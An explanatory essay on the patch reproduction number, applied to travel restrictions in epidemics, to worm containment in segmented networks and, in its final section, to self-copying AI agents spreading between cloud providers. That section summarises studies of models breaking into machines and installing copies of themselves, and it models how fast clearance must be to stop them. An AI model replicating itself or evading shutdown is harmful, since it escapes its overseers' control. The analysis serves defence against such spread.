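The simplified formulas have no such ceiling. Their R* is the ratio of actual to critical traffic, so it can be used directly in the first version.

### Is a tenfold cut enough?

Colizza and Vespignani write that, with real figures for modern transport in their formula, a tenfold cut in travel is not enough to get below the threshold. They do not show the calculation, but their figures for the world's airports can be used to check it. The result depends heavily on w0, the daily traffic between two airports with one connection each. The quietest real routes average about 0.01 travellers a day, while Apolloni and colleagues set w0 to 1. The table uses the airport network described earlier, a three-day infectious period and whole numbers of travellers.

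| R0 | Cut needed if w0 = 0.01 | Cut needed if w0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70% | 99.7% |
| 1.2 | 91% | 99.91% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 99% | 99.99% |

With the higher traffic, the claim holds in every row. With the lower traffic, a tenfold cut in travel would be enough to keep an outbreak local if the infection's R0 is below about 1.2.

The cut in travel needed to keep an outbreak local also depends on the shape of the network. On a network with very large hubs, Apolloni and colleagues calculate an R* of about 10 at R0 = 1.05 and about 1,000 at R0 = 2, which would require cuts of 90% and 99.9%. On their network with smaller hubs, a 90% cut would again be enough up to an R0 of about 1.2. If every route on that network also carried the same traffic, infections with an R0 below 1.2 would not spread widely even without restrictions.

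The claim is therefore safe for an infection as contagious as a typical pandemic but doubtful for a barely contagious one, which is the case the formula describes best. The claim also covers only air travel. Commuters carry infection between neighbouring cities, and if commuting alone keeps R* above 1, cutting flights cannot bring it below 1.

### How much time a smaller cut gains

Early in an outbreak, the number of infectious people grows as e^(rt), where r is the growth rate, and the number who travel grows in proportion. If only a share s of travellers still set out, the flow of carriers is s × e^(rt). Without restrictions, the flow would have reached that level earlier, by

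delay = ln(1/s)/r

Each halving of travel delays an outbreak's spread to another patch by one doubling time. A 90% cut delays it by 3.3 doubling times, a 99% cut by 6.6 and a 99.9% cut by about ten. If cases double every four days, these delays are 13, 27 and 40 days.

The delay from a travel restriction is short compared with the length of an outbreak in a large city. If R0 is 2, an infection that starts from one case in a city of ten million doubles about 20 times before it peaks. A 90% cut in travel delays the first outbreak elsewhere, but most of the city's own outbreak is still to come, and many more carriers will leave. The restriction prevents spread only if the city's outbreak ends, or the authorities suppress it, before any carrier starts an outbreak elsewhere.

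### Influenza in 2009

Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40% after the international alert about a new H1N1 influenza virus in April 2009. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, simulated the pandemic with and without this fall. Their model divides the world into 3,362 patches around transport hubs in 220 countries. It uses airline records to move individual passengers between patches, and adds commuting data from more than 30 countries. The simulated outbreak starts near La Gloria in Mexico on 18 February, with R0 set to 1.75, the value that best reproduced the dates on which the virus reached other countries.

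The fall in traffic delayed the first imported case in other countries by less than three days on average. Bajardi and colleagues then simulated larger cuts that began on 25 April, the day after the alert, and never eased. A 90% cut delayed the first case by about two weeks, and by less than 20 days in every country they examined. Starting the restrictions earlier, even six weeks before the alert, did not push the delay beyond 20 days. This follows from the formula above, in which the delay depends on the size of the cut and the growth rate. Once a cut is in place before the first carriers leave, starting it even sooner adds no further delay.

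The formula also comes close to the simulated numbers. With R0 = 1.75, a latent period (the time between infection and becoming infectious) of 1.1 days and an infectious period of 2.5 days, cases double about every 3.8 days. A 40% cut in travel should therefore delay spread by 2.8 days and a 90% cut by 12.6 days. The comparison for the 90% cut is inexact because Bajardi and colleagues measured the larger cuts against a scenario that already included the observed fall in traffic. Against that scenario, the formula gives about ten days. Mexico's control measures probably account for some of the difference, since they temporarily slowed the outbreak and so lengthened the delay.

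This is evidence that travel restrictions delay an outbreak's spread, not that they prevent it. In the paper's theoretical model, R* fell below 1 only if R0 was extremely low or the cut in travel was extremely large. The scenarios without restrictions were only simulated, but the simulation model reproduced both the arrival dates used to fit it and the share of imported cases among all cases in the United Kingdom and Germany. Bajardi and colleagues think a two-week delay would be useful for strengthening surveillance but far too short for developing and distributing a vaccine.

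Flight restrictions achieve less where people can also cross a border by land. *Lessons from past pandemics*, a systematic review, describes a model of the same pandemic in Hong Kong. In the model, cutting air travel from infected regions by 99% delayed the epidemic peak by up to two weeks, and restricting land travel from China as well delayed it by about three and a half weeks. Neither a 90% nor a 99% cut reduced the size of the epidemic by more than 10%.

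### The Wuhan travel ban

China imposed a travel ban on Wuhan on 23 January 2020, when the city had most of the country's coronavirus infections. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) studied the ban with a version of the same global model. They assumed that the epidemic began with 40 infections between 15 November and 1 December, and fitted R0 to the cases other countries had imported. This gave an R0 of 2.57 and a doubling time of 4.2 days.

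The Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only about three days. By 31 January, infections outside Wuhan were about 10% lower than they would have been without the ban, though the reduction ranged from 1% to 58% between places. In the model, Wuhan had about 118,000 infections by the day before the ban, and the rest of the mainland had about 7,500. According to *Human mobility and outbreak origins in epidemic spread*, 130 Chinese cities by then had a more than 50% chance of having received at least one case.

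A late travel ban achieves little because each day of travel before the ban leads to as many later infections as each day the ban prevents. Suppose infections grow at the same rate r in every city. The number of carriers leaving Wuhan on day x is proportional to e^(rx), and by a later day t each has led to a number of infections proportional to e^(r(t−x)). The product is e^(rt), which does not depend on x, because early carriers are fewer but their infections have longer to grow.

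If the ban began around day 60 of the epidemic, then by 31 January it had removed the contribution of 8 days out of 68, or 12%. By 1 March it would have removed the contribution of 38 days out of 98, which corresponds to a delay of three days. Both figures are close to the simulated ones, although the calculation ignores all differences between cities.

The effect on other countries was larger at first, because Wuhan had been the source of about 86% of the cases exported from mainland China. In the model, the ban reduced exported cases by 77% in early February, but they rose again over the following weeks as outbreaks grew in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review from early in the pandemic, reports similar estimates from other groups. These groups put the delay within China at two to three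 days, and one estimated that restrictions on travel from China would delay the arrival of cases by about 11 days in Africa and 9 in South America.

Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated cuts of 40% and 90% in all travel to and from mainland China, with and without a fall in transmission there. The table shows how many detected cases other countries would import per day by 1 March.

| Transmission in China | 40% less travel | 90% less travel |
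|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 170 | 35 |
| Reduced by 25% | 26 | 5 |

When transmission was unchanged, even the 90% cut in travel delayed the epidemic in mainland China by no more than two weeks. Combining the smaller travel cut with a 25% fall in transmission led to fewer exported cases than the larger travel cut alone. When transmission fell by half, exported cases stayed in single digits.

Lower transmission slows growth, which lengthens the delay a given travel cut produces. If the latent and infectious periods are equally long, the delay from a 90% cut rises from 14 days to 22 when transmission falls by 25%, and to about 65 when it falls by half. Lower transmission also lowers R*. By the formula for whole travellers, halving an R0 of 2.57 reduces R* about sixfold, as much as an 84% cut in travel.

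The Wuhan travel ban therefore also delayed spread. China's domestic measures began at about the same time, so only a model can separate the effects of the ban from theirs. The model's projections for each province correlated well (0.74) with reported cases, which the model had not used. The number of cases that other countries detected after 23 January matched the scenario in which transmission fell by half.

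### New Zealand's closed border

Before 2020, the World Health Organization advised against closing borders in a pandemic, partly because closures could be discriminatory and disrupt economies. A review of 15 studies, summarised in *Lessons from past pandemics*, concluded that travel restrictions and border closures would do little to control pandemic influenza. In 2020, New Zealand went further than a partial cut in travel. According to *Going hard and early*, it closed its border to non-New Zealanders on 20 March, and from 9 April everyone who returned had to spend 14 days in managed isolation in hotels that the government had taken over.

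Huang, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the COVID‐19 related border restrictions on influenza*, used this border closure to study other viruses. By May 2020, a national lockdown had ended community transmission of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in small children. Domestic restrictions were then largely absent for long periods while the border stayed closed, so they could study the border measures separately, which studies in other countries could not do. They compared virus detections in hospitals, general practices, community cohorts and laboratories with those from 2015 to 2019.

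Between May 2020 and February 2022, influenza detections in New Zealand fell by more than 99%. Laboratories detected the virus 21 times, and 17 of those detections were in travellers in quarantine. RSV detections were down by more than 97% until the government allowed quarantine-free travel with Australia in April 2021. Hospitals began to admit RSV patients two weeks later, and detections rose well above their usual level. Influenza did not return then, probably because Australia had very little of it at the time. It returned in 2022, with the first hospital cases five weeks after the government began to reopen the border.

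Detections of rhinovirus, the main cause of the common cold, fell by 82% during the lockdown but were 18% above normal while the border was closed. Closing a border cannot remove a virus already spreading inside the country. The contrast with rhinovirus also suggests that influenza did not fall only because of less testing or more careful behaviour. Quarantined travellers tested positive for influenza and RSV, so both viruses did reach the border.

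The coronavirus was harder to keep out. In *Real-Time Genomics for Tracking Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Border Incursions*, Douglas, Geoghegan and colleagues (2021) traced every known community outbreak from the first elimination in May 2020 to the end of April 2021. About 135,000 people had passed through quarantine between the start of the pandemic and then. The 13 outbreaks led to 225 community cases and three deaths. Seven came from quarantine facilities, three from airline workers and one from a ship. In one case, the virus probably passed between two people who had used the same lift a few minutes apart.

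Eleven of the 13 outbreaks had six or fewer community cases. The other two, whose sources nobody found, led to stay-at-home orders in Auckland, and one of them accounted for 179 of the 225 cases.

New Zealand recorded 1,030 cases from June 2020 to April 2021, about 800 of which never reached the community. There were 13 leaks, so the border stopped roughly 98% of known infections. But at an R0 of 2.5, the simple formula gives each leaked case a 60% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, so without further measures at least one of the 13 would almost certainly have done so. The closure worked because health officials also traced contacts and imposed lockdowns when a leak occurred.

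How effective border controls need to be depends on how much the disease is already spreading inside the country. *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals* notes that intercepting 95% of imported cases would be a good result for a country with an ongoing epidemic, but not for one that aims at elimination. A few more chains of infection change little in a country that already has many, whereas a single missed case can start the first chain in a country that has none.

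In August 2021, New Zealand detected a community case of the more contagious Delta variant with no clear link to the border. *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework* reports that a rapid response suppressed the outbreak but did not eliminate it. Until then, the country had confirmed only about 3,000 cases, equal to 0.06% of its population, and 38% of those eligible had received at least one vaccine dose. This is evidence that the border closure worked as prevention against COVID-19 for about 15 months and against influenza for nearly two years. Both viruses returned once the border reopened, so over a longer period the closure delayed them, in the case of COVID-19 for long enough that vaccines arrived. New Zealand had advantages that most countries lack, since it has no land border and could limit arrivals to the capacity of its quarantine hotels, about 4,000 people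 at a time.

### Travellers who avoid infected places

People also change their travel plans without government orders. Meloni, Perra and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling human mobility responses to the large-scale spreading of infectious diseases*, simulated two such reactions among three million people in 3,000 patches. Travellers passed through other patches on the way to their destination and returned home by the same route. In the first, people cancelled trips more often when a larger share of the population at their destination was infected. In the second, they still travelled but took detours around infected patches.

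When people cancelled trips, fewer patches had an outbreak. When they took detours instead, slightly fewer patches had an outbreak close to the invasion threshold, but considerably more did when R0 or the travel rate was higher. Some people who take detours are infected, and they carry the infection through places it would otherwise have reached later or not at all. Near the threshold, detours spread the few carriers so thinly that most fail to start an outbreak. With more travel, nearly every place on the new routes has an outbreak.

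Meloni and colleagues found the same pattern using data on 3,618 airports. They simulated an epidemic that started in New York with R0 = 2. When travellers did not react to the epidemic, the infection reached a few hubs first and spread from them to smaller airports. When travellers reacted, the early infections elsewhere came directly from New York, and the infection spread much faster.

Neither reaction changed the threshold, because early in the spread travellers have no reason to avoid most destinations. This result depends on how the model represents caution. At R0 = 2, at most about 15% of a patch is infectious at once, so people in the model cancel at most about 15% of trips there. Real travellers may react to news instead. Traffic to and from Mexico fell by 40% in 2009, when probably only a small share of Mexicans were infectious. If people avoid an infected country that strongly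 from the start, and its residents also travel less, R* falls by about as much as the traffic. A 40% fall would still not bring an R* of 10 below 1.

### Estimating R* from outbreaks

For human epidemics, researchers usually calculate R* instead of measuring it, as Apolloni and colleagues did for the 2009 pandemic. Bajardi and colleagues and Chinazzi and colleagues fit their models to arrival dates and imported cases, but they use these data to estimate R0 and take travel from airline records. Veterinary epidemiologists have come closer to estimating R* directly. After the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, for instance, they estimated how many other farms each infected farm had infected.

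In principle, R* for towns or countries would be simple to estimate directly. When R* is below 1, one introduction leads to an average of 1/(1 − R*) infected patches, including the first. If 20 separate introductions led to 25 infected towns in total, the average would be 1.25 and R* about 0.2. When R* is above 1, researchers would have to count how many new patches each early patch infected, which requires knowing where each outbreak came from.

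Genome sequencing can supply some of that information. Douglas and colleagues had good-quality genomes for 85% of the cases in New Zealand's 13 outbreaks. In one outbreak, sequencing linked a shop worker in central Auckland to a cluster that had begun at a quarantine facility. The only other known connection was that the shop stood about 50 metres from a place the first patient had visited. But the researchers could not find the source of either of the two outbreaks that led to lockdowns.

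Few countries have data this complete. Chinazzi and colleagues estimate that China detected only about one infection in four in early 2020, so small outbreaks in many towns probably went unnoticed. Missing them makes estimates of R* too low. Control measures also lower any estimate, because researchers observe only the spread that remains after governments and travellers have reacted. An estimate from New Zealand's outbreaks would reflect contact tracing and the lockdown of its largest city, so it would be a poor guide to how far the virus could spread without these measures.

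Without direct estimates, it is hard to say in advance how strict a restriction must be. At R0 = 1.2, R* is about 11 under one assumption about traffic on the quietest air routes and about 1,100 under the other. A 95% cut in air travel would contain the infection in the first case but delay its spread by only a few doubling times in the second.

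## Computer worms in segmented networks

R* is hard to estimate for cities and countries because nobody sees every infected traveller. The operator of a company network can record nearly all the traffic between its parts and limit it automatically. Security researchers have therefore calculated how strict the limits must be to stop a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Their condition closely resembles R* < 1, although they counted infected machines rather than infected patches.

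### Why local sharing slows a virus

Around 1990, computer viruses spread mostly on floppy disks. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) explains how Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, at IBM, modelled this spread with two rates. An infected machine passes the virus on at the virus's "birth rate", and someone finds and removes it at its "death rate". A cleaned machine can catch the virus again, so this is an SIS model. The virus can spread only if its birth rate exceeds its death rate (R0 > 1).

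A virus above this threshold would at first grow exponentially if everyone swapped disks with everyone else, but most people swap with the same few colleagues. Once those colleagues have the virus, further swaps with them infect no new machines, and only machines at the edge of the infected group can spread it. In the extreme case of a row of machines that each share disks only with their two neighbours, the infected group always has two edges, so it grows at a steady pace. White and colleagues find that with localised sharing the global spread can be very slow, "even roughly linear".

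Over six years, IBM tracked virus incidents on several hundred thousand PCs, mostly American. Viruses took months or years to become widespread, and even the most common reached only a small percentage of machines. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this slower-than-exponential growth to people exchanging software mostly locally. Other conditions also changed, so the records don't show how much of the slowness was due to sharing patterns. The Brain virus, for example, could infect a PC only when the PC started up from a floppy disk, and it became rare once most PCs had hard disks.

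Localised sharing slows spread without creating an invasion threshold. As with SIS infections in large herds, a virus that persists in one office will eventually reach the next unless someone ends the local outbreak first. Kephart and White suggested a "kill signal", in which staff who find an infected machine also check its neighbours. They thought this might explain why so few machines in well-protected businesses had viruses.

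### Cutting off infected cells

Worms later spread too fast for human checks. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Many worms of that period found new machines by trying network addresses at random, a method called scanning. Most attempts fail because few addresses belong to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine stands out by its many failed attempts.

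*Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) describes a defence that limits a worm's spread by dividing the network into cells, which can be as small as one machine. A device at the border of each cell monitors outgoing connections. A worm can spread freely within a cell, but once the device has detected enough scans, it blocks infected machines from reaching other cells.

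Stuart Staniford had found earlier that such a system has an epidemic threshold. If an infected machine finds more than one victim on average before a device blocks it, the worm spreads exponentially, and if it finds fewer, the worm dies out. Let T be the number of scans a device allows, h the share of scans aimed at addresses inside the company's network, and v the share of those addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Then

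victims per infected machine = T × h × v

Weaver and colleagues simulated a network of 131,072 addresses divided into 512 cells of 256. The devices allowed ten scans, and half of all scans stayed inside the network. The threshold was at 20% of addresses being vulnerable, where 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.

### From infected machines to infected cells

The formula counts machines and R* counts patches, but in this simulation the two numbers are almost equal early in the spread. The worm did not favour its own cell, so 511 of every 512 scans inside the network went to other cells, and nearly every early victim was the first machine infected in its cell. The terms then correspond as follows.

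| Epidemics | Worm containment |
|---|---|
| Patch | Cell |
| Infectious traveller | Scan that leaves the cell |
| Chance that an arrival starts an outbreak | Chance that a scan reaches a vulnerable machine (v) |
| End of the local outbreak | Device blocks the infected machines |
| R* | Average number of cells that one infected cell infects before the block |

An infected computer sends out copies of the worm but stays where it is, so R* keeps rising with traffic and has no peak like the one for traded cattle.

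The two counts differ if the worm also spreads within each cell. When devices block machines one at a time, every infected machine gets its own allowance of scans, so

R* = (infected machines per infected cell) × T × h × v

This has the same form as the household formula. The table shows the consequences if the worm infects every vulnerable machine in a cell and each machine is allowed ten scans, half of them inside the network.

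| Addresses per cell | Largest share of vulnerable machines at which the worm still dies out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 16 | 8.7% |
| 256 | 2.6% |

A network with large cells could be well below the threshold for machines and still above the threshold for cells. Weaver and colleagues recommend small cells, with devices as close to the individual machines as the budget allows. The problem also disappears if the device blocks the whole cell after ten scans in total, but this cuts off healthy machines too.

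### What a defender can change

Each factor in the formula suggests a defence. A company can lower v by spreading its machines over more addresses. If it places 65,536 workstations at random in a private range of about 16.8 million addresses, at most one address in 256 belongs to a vulnerable machine. Ten scans then find at most about 0.04 victims on average, even if all ten stay inside the network.

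Lowering T is harder, because devices that block too readily also cut off legitimate users. Weaver and colleagues designed a detector that stops a scanning machine after fewer than ten scans, with very few false alarms. They tested it on traffic between a network of 6,000 machines and the internet. They could not obtain recordings of traffic inside a company, where the cells would be, so its performance there is inferred.

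The formula also assumes that every machine sits behind a device. A single infected machine without one could scan 65,536 addresses in under two hours at ten a second. At v = 1%, it would find about 650 victims, while a machine whose device cuts it off after ten scans would find at most 0.1 on average.

Weaver and colleagues then let the devices warn one another. Each time one device blocked a machine, all the others slightly lowered their T. Above the threshold, this greatly reduced the share of vulnerable machines that a worm infected, but it barely changed the threshold, because there are too few warnings early in the spread to have much effect. Cautious travellers left the invasion threshold unchanged for the same reason.

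Warnings can greatly reduce the size of an outbreak above the threshold. Suppose 25% of addresses are vulnerable, so that each infected machine finds 1.25 victims at first. By a rough calculation, a wide outbreak infects about 37% of the vulnerable machines without warnings, and about 4% if each warning lowers T by 0.03%, the largest reduction in the simulations. Both the calculation and the simulations assume that warnings arrive instantly, which favours the defender. Frequent false alarms could set off a cascade in which the devices shut down much of the network.

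### Limiting the rate or the total

Some defences limit how fast a machine can contact new addresses. Like a partial travel ban, this delays a worm's spread without preventing it. Weaver and colleagues consider 256 vulnerable machines among 65,536 addresses, with half of a worm's scans inside that range. The number of infected machines doubles about every 8.5 minutes if the limit is one scan a second, and every 8.5 hours if it is one a minute. The slower rate gives staff time to notice and respond.

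Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, limit the total number of addresses that each machine may contact over several weeks. They use a branching process, with each machine in effect its own cell. The worm is certain to die out if and only if

limit on contacts ≤ 1/v

For a worm that scans the whole internet, h is 1, so this becomes the previous threshold with T replaced by the limit. About 360,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses were vulnerable to Code Red, which gives a limit of 11,930 contacts. For SQL Slammer, with about 120,000 vulnerable machines, the limit is 35,791.

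Sellke and colleagues calculate that if each machine could contact at most 10,000 addresses, there would be a 99% probability of Code Red infecting fewer than 360 machines, about 0.1% of those vulnerable. Each infected machine would have infected 0.84 others on average. This method doesn't need to detect the worm, and records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggest that ordinary users rarely come near such a limit.

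The figures apply only to worms that pick addresses uniformly at random from the whole internet. If a worm concentrates on addresses where vulnerable machines are common, v is higher and the safe limit is lower. Neither analysis covers worms that find their targets without scanning.

### A cyber-physical model with a different threshold

*Digital Epidemiology with Awareness-Based Event-Triggered Migration in Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models a human disease rather than malware. In the physical layer, people from separate residences meet at shared places such as offices and stations. The "cyber" layer is a digital network that carries news of the epidemic between them, and people who have heard the news are less likely to catch the disease. The model's threshold is the share of informed people in a residence above which some residents move to other residences,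 rather than a condition for the disease to spread between patches.

The disease can grow if its transmission rate exceeds

β_c = μ/Λ

where μ is the recovery rate and Λ is the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix. The matrix records how many people from each residence an infected person can meet, reduced to allow for the protection that awareness gives.

This is a condition on R0 for the whole system, not an invasion threshold. If nobody travels, it becomes R0 > 1 in the residence where the disease spreads most easily, although R* is then zero.

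The formula also explains a result that Li and colleagues call counterintuitive, that a little more travel can reduce infections. Suppose that all residences are the same size and equally linked to every shared place, and that there are three residences for each shared place, as in their standard settings. If a share g of residents travels, then Λ is proportional to

(1 − g)² + 3g²

This is 1 when nobody travels, falls to 0.75 when a quarter of residents do, and returns to 1 when half do. It falls at first because travel thins out the homes, then rises because more travel crowds the shared places. The critical transmission rate is therefore a third higher at g = 25% than without travel. This is the same crowding effect as in the earlier commuting models, and it doesn't depend on whether carriers reach new patches.

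The migration that awareness triggers does not appear in the matrix, so it cannot change this threshold. In the simulations, it lowered the epidemic's peak when residences differed in size and made almost no difference when they were equal. The simulations could not have tested an invasion threshold either, because they started with 1% of people infected, about 68 across 15 residences, and most residences therefore had a case from the beginning.

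### When one supplier infects many patches at once

R* describes an infection that passes from one patch to the next, but digital infections can also reach many patches at once from a common source. *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly* (APS Physics, 2001) contrasts biological diseases, which pass from person to person, with computer viruses, which can reach many machines at once from one server.

The NotPetya malware spread this way on 27 June 2017. It entered many organisations through a tampered update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and then spread by itself inside their networks. One victim was the Danish shipping company Maersk, whose chairman later said it had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

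An infection like this can do great damage with R* far below 1. If s patches start out infected, the earlier formula for the average total becomes

s/(1 − R*)

At R* = 0.4, one infected organisation leads to about 1.7 infections in total, including its own, so 1,000 organisations infected by the same update lead to about 1,700. Restricting traffic between the organisations can prevent at most the 700 or so infections that follow the first 1,000. A modeller could treat the supplier as a hub with thousands of links, but R* would then be an average dominated by that one patch, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the supplier became infected.

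Dividing each organisation's network into cells would still help, because the update determines only where the infection enters. A company that ran the accounting program on a few machines in one Ukrainian office could have lost those machines, or that office, instead of its worldwide network.

In September 2025, a self-copying worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. The shared registry also helped with containment, because GitHub, which runs it, could remove the affected packages and block new uploads that carried the worm. CISA's figure counts packages, not how many developers each infected developer passed the worm to, so it cannot be used to estimate R*.

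## Cloud providers as patches for self-copying AI agents

GitHub could help contain Shai-Hulud because it ran the registry through which the worm spread. No single company would have that control over an AI agent that copied itself from one cloud provider to another. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a command line. A self-copying agent would start a working copy of itself on another machine, and that copy could do the same. Each provider could shut down the copies on its own machines but not those elsewhere. Whether the copies spread widely therefore depends on how many other providers they reach before the first provider removes them.

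### Translating the model

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, come closest to modeling how self-copying agents spread between cloud providers. They track the number of agents in a single population. In each period, an agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a share μ of the existing agents disappears. If the agents work alone, the population grows when κq > μ, or equivalently when R0 = κq/μ is greater than 1. The next section explains how cooperation changes this condition. Because the model has only one population, it cannot show whether agents that multiply at one provider also reach others. Nobody appears to have published a model with cloud providers as patches, so the following translation is new and untested.

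| Epidemics | Self-copying agents |
|---|---|
| Person | Host: a machine or account able to run a copy |
| Infectious person | Running copy |
| Patch | Provider or organisation under one authority that can detect and shut down copies |
| Infectious traveller | Copy started in another patch |
| Recovery | Shutdown of one copy |
| End of the local outbreak | Clearance: the authority removes every copy |

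Crawley and Tanaka's definition of a population member also works for a running copy of an AI agent. A member must be an active system that can help add more members. A file of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, does not count until somebody or something runs it. A controlling agent and its helper agents count as one member if they act as one system.

Patches are defined by who can shut copies down, so two data centres on different continents form one patch if the same security team can stop copies in both. Dividing a single provider into smaller patches is riskier. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined public set-ups for testing AI agents and found that some test runs on the same machine could exchange data although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Two customer accounts that look like separate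 patches may therefore behave like one.

With these definitions, the patch reproduction number is

R* = running copies × successful transfers per copy per day × days until clearance × establishment probability

The first three terms give the number of copies that one provider's population starts elsewhere. The last term is the chance that such a copy founds a lasting population rather than disappearing after a few hours. Prentice and colleagues' formula for cattle herds has the same structure, with infected animals in place of copies and sales in place of transfers.

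Here is a hypothetical case in which all four numbers are invented. A provider has 50 running copies on average, each copy starts another one elsewhere once in 100 days, the provider needs 20 days to remove them all, and one in five new arrivals establishes itself. Then

R* = 50 × 0.01 × 20 × 0.2 = 2

The 50 copies run for 1,000 copy-days in total and start ten copies at other providers, two of which establish themselves. Under the earlier formula 1 − 1/R0, an establishment probability of 0.2 corresponds to an R0 of 1.25, so these copies multiply only slightly faster than they are removed. If R0 were 2, half of the arrivals would establish themselves and R* would be 5.

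### Clearance while the copies are still multiplying

If the number of copies is steady, halving the clearance time halves R*. But a population that started from one copy may still be growing when the provider finds it. Suppose that it doubles every 2.5 days. After t days, the copies have run for a total of

(2.5/ln 2) × (2^(t/2.5) − 1) copy-days

This comes to 920 copy-days after 20 days, close to the 1,000 of the steady case, and R* is 1.8. After ten days it comes to only 54 copy-days, because 16 copies are running by then. Halving the clearance time therefore lowers R* 17-fold, to 0.11. In general, halving the clearance time divides R* by one plus the number of copies running at the halfway point.

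The table compares the steady case with two others, unlimited doubling and doubling that stops at 50 copies, for instance because no machines are left. The other two terms are unchanged.

| Days until clearance | R*, steady 50 copies | R*, doubling every 2.5 days | R*, doubling up to 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 3 | 30 | 1.9 |

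Fast clearance matters most in the first two weeks, before the copies fill the available machines. Slowing their growth also lowers R*. If staff removed individual copies fast enough to stretch the doubling time to five days, R* at a clearance time of 20 days would fall from 1.8 to 0.22, even if they took just as long to find the whole population.

### Can current models copy themselves?

Most of the published evidence concerns whether a model can make a working copy of itself. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 succeeded at least once. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The systems already had access to the target device, so this is evidence about spread within a patch.

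RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, split replication into smaller skills such as obtaining computing resources and staying active on them. Its main result, as summarised in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. A success rate of only 7% per try is enough to reach that mark if the tries are independent. RepliBench scored the skills separately and never tested the whole sequence.

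Air and colleagues did test the whole sequence, in which a model had to break into another machine and start a working copy there. The targets were deliberately easy, each with one known type of weakness and no defences. The table shows how often models succeeded against the first target. Air and colleagues leave out runs in which a model refused the task, but the last column counts these as failures.

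| Model | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 73% |

The two Qwen models copied themselves, which is possible because anyone can download their weights. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights are secret, installed a copy of Qwen instead. Success rates have risen steeply. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of runs.

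Air and colleagues also let Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It made three transfers in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This is the closest to a demonstration of migration between patches, but two of the machines belonged to the same provider, so only two of the transfers crossed between providers. The researchers had also rented all four machines and prepared the targets themselves, so the experiment did not test whether any provider could notice and stop the spread.

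In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured growth inside one patch. They released an AI-driven worm on an isolated test network of 33 machines with common vulnerabilities. Over 15 runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days, or a doubling about every 1.6 days. The researchers chose how many machines were vulnerable, and a better-maintained network would have fewer.

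The evidence is weaker for small models on household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the steps but make mistakes when they combine them. Larger models managed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI company Anthropic, expect small models to match the larger ones by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate, and they estimate a doubling time of days. According to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*, they call this timeline a rough projection and say that a full rogue replicator does not exist yet.

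AI developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

### From attempts to transfers

Air and colleagues measured successes per attempt, whereas R* depends on successes per copy per day. Three transfers in 161 minutes would be about 27 a day, 2,700 times the rate in the hypothetical case. But a real copy would spend most of its time looking for a machine it could break into, and no study has measured how long this takes.

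The success rate per attempt is still useful if attempts can give the copies away. Suppose that each attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, has a 2% chance of leading the provider to find and remove all its copies. The copies then make 50 attempts on average before clearance. At a success rate of 6%, three of these succeed, and if one in five arrivals establishes itself, R* is 0.6. At 33% it is 3.3, and at 81% it is 8.1. More generally,

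R* = success rate per attempt × establishment probability ÷ chance of clearance per attempt

R* here does not depend on the number of copies or their speed, because more or faster copies make the same number of attempts before the provider reacts, just in less time. A defence against computer worms that allows an infected machine ten scans relies on the same principle. Any detection that does not depend on attempts, such as a routine check for unpaid bills, lowers R* further.

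A rising success rate is worrying even if nothing else changes, because a better model makes more transfers for the same number of alarms. With an establishment probability of 0.2, keeping R* below 1 requires each attempt to have at least a 6.6% chance of ending in clearance at a success rate of 33%, and a 16% chance at a success rate of 81%. Nobody has published a measurement of the chance of clearance for a real provider, and the success rates were measured on easy targets.

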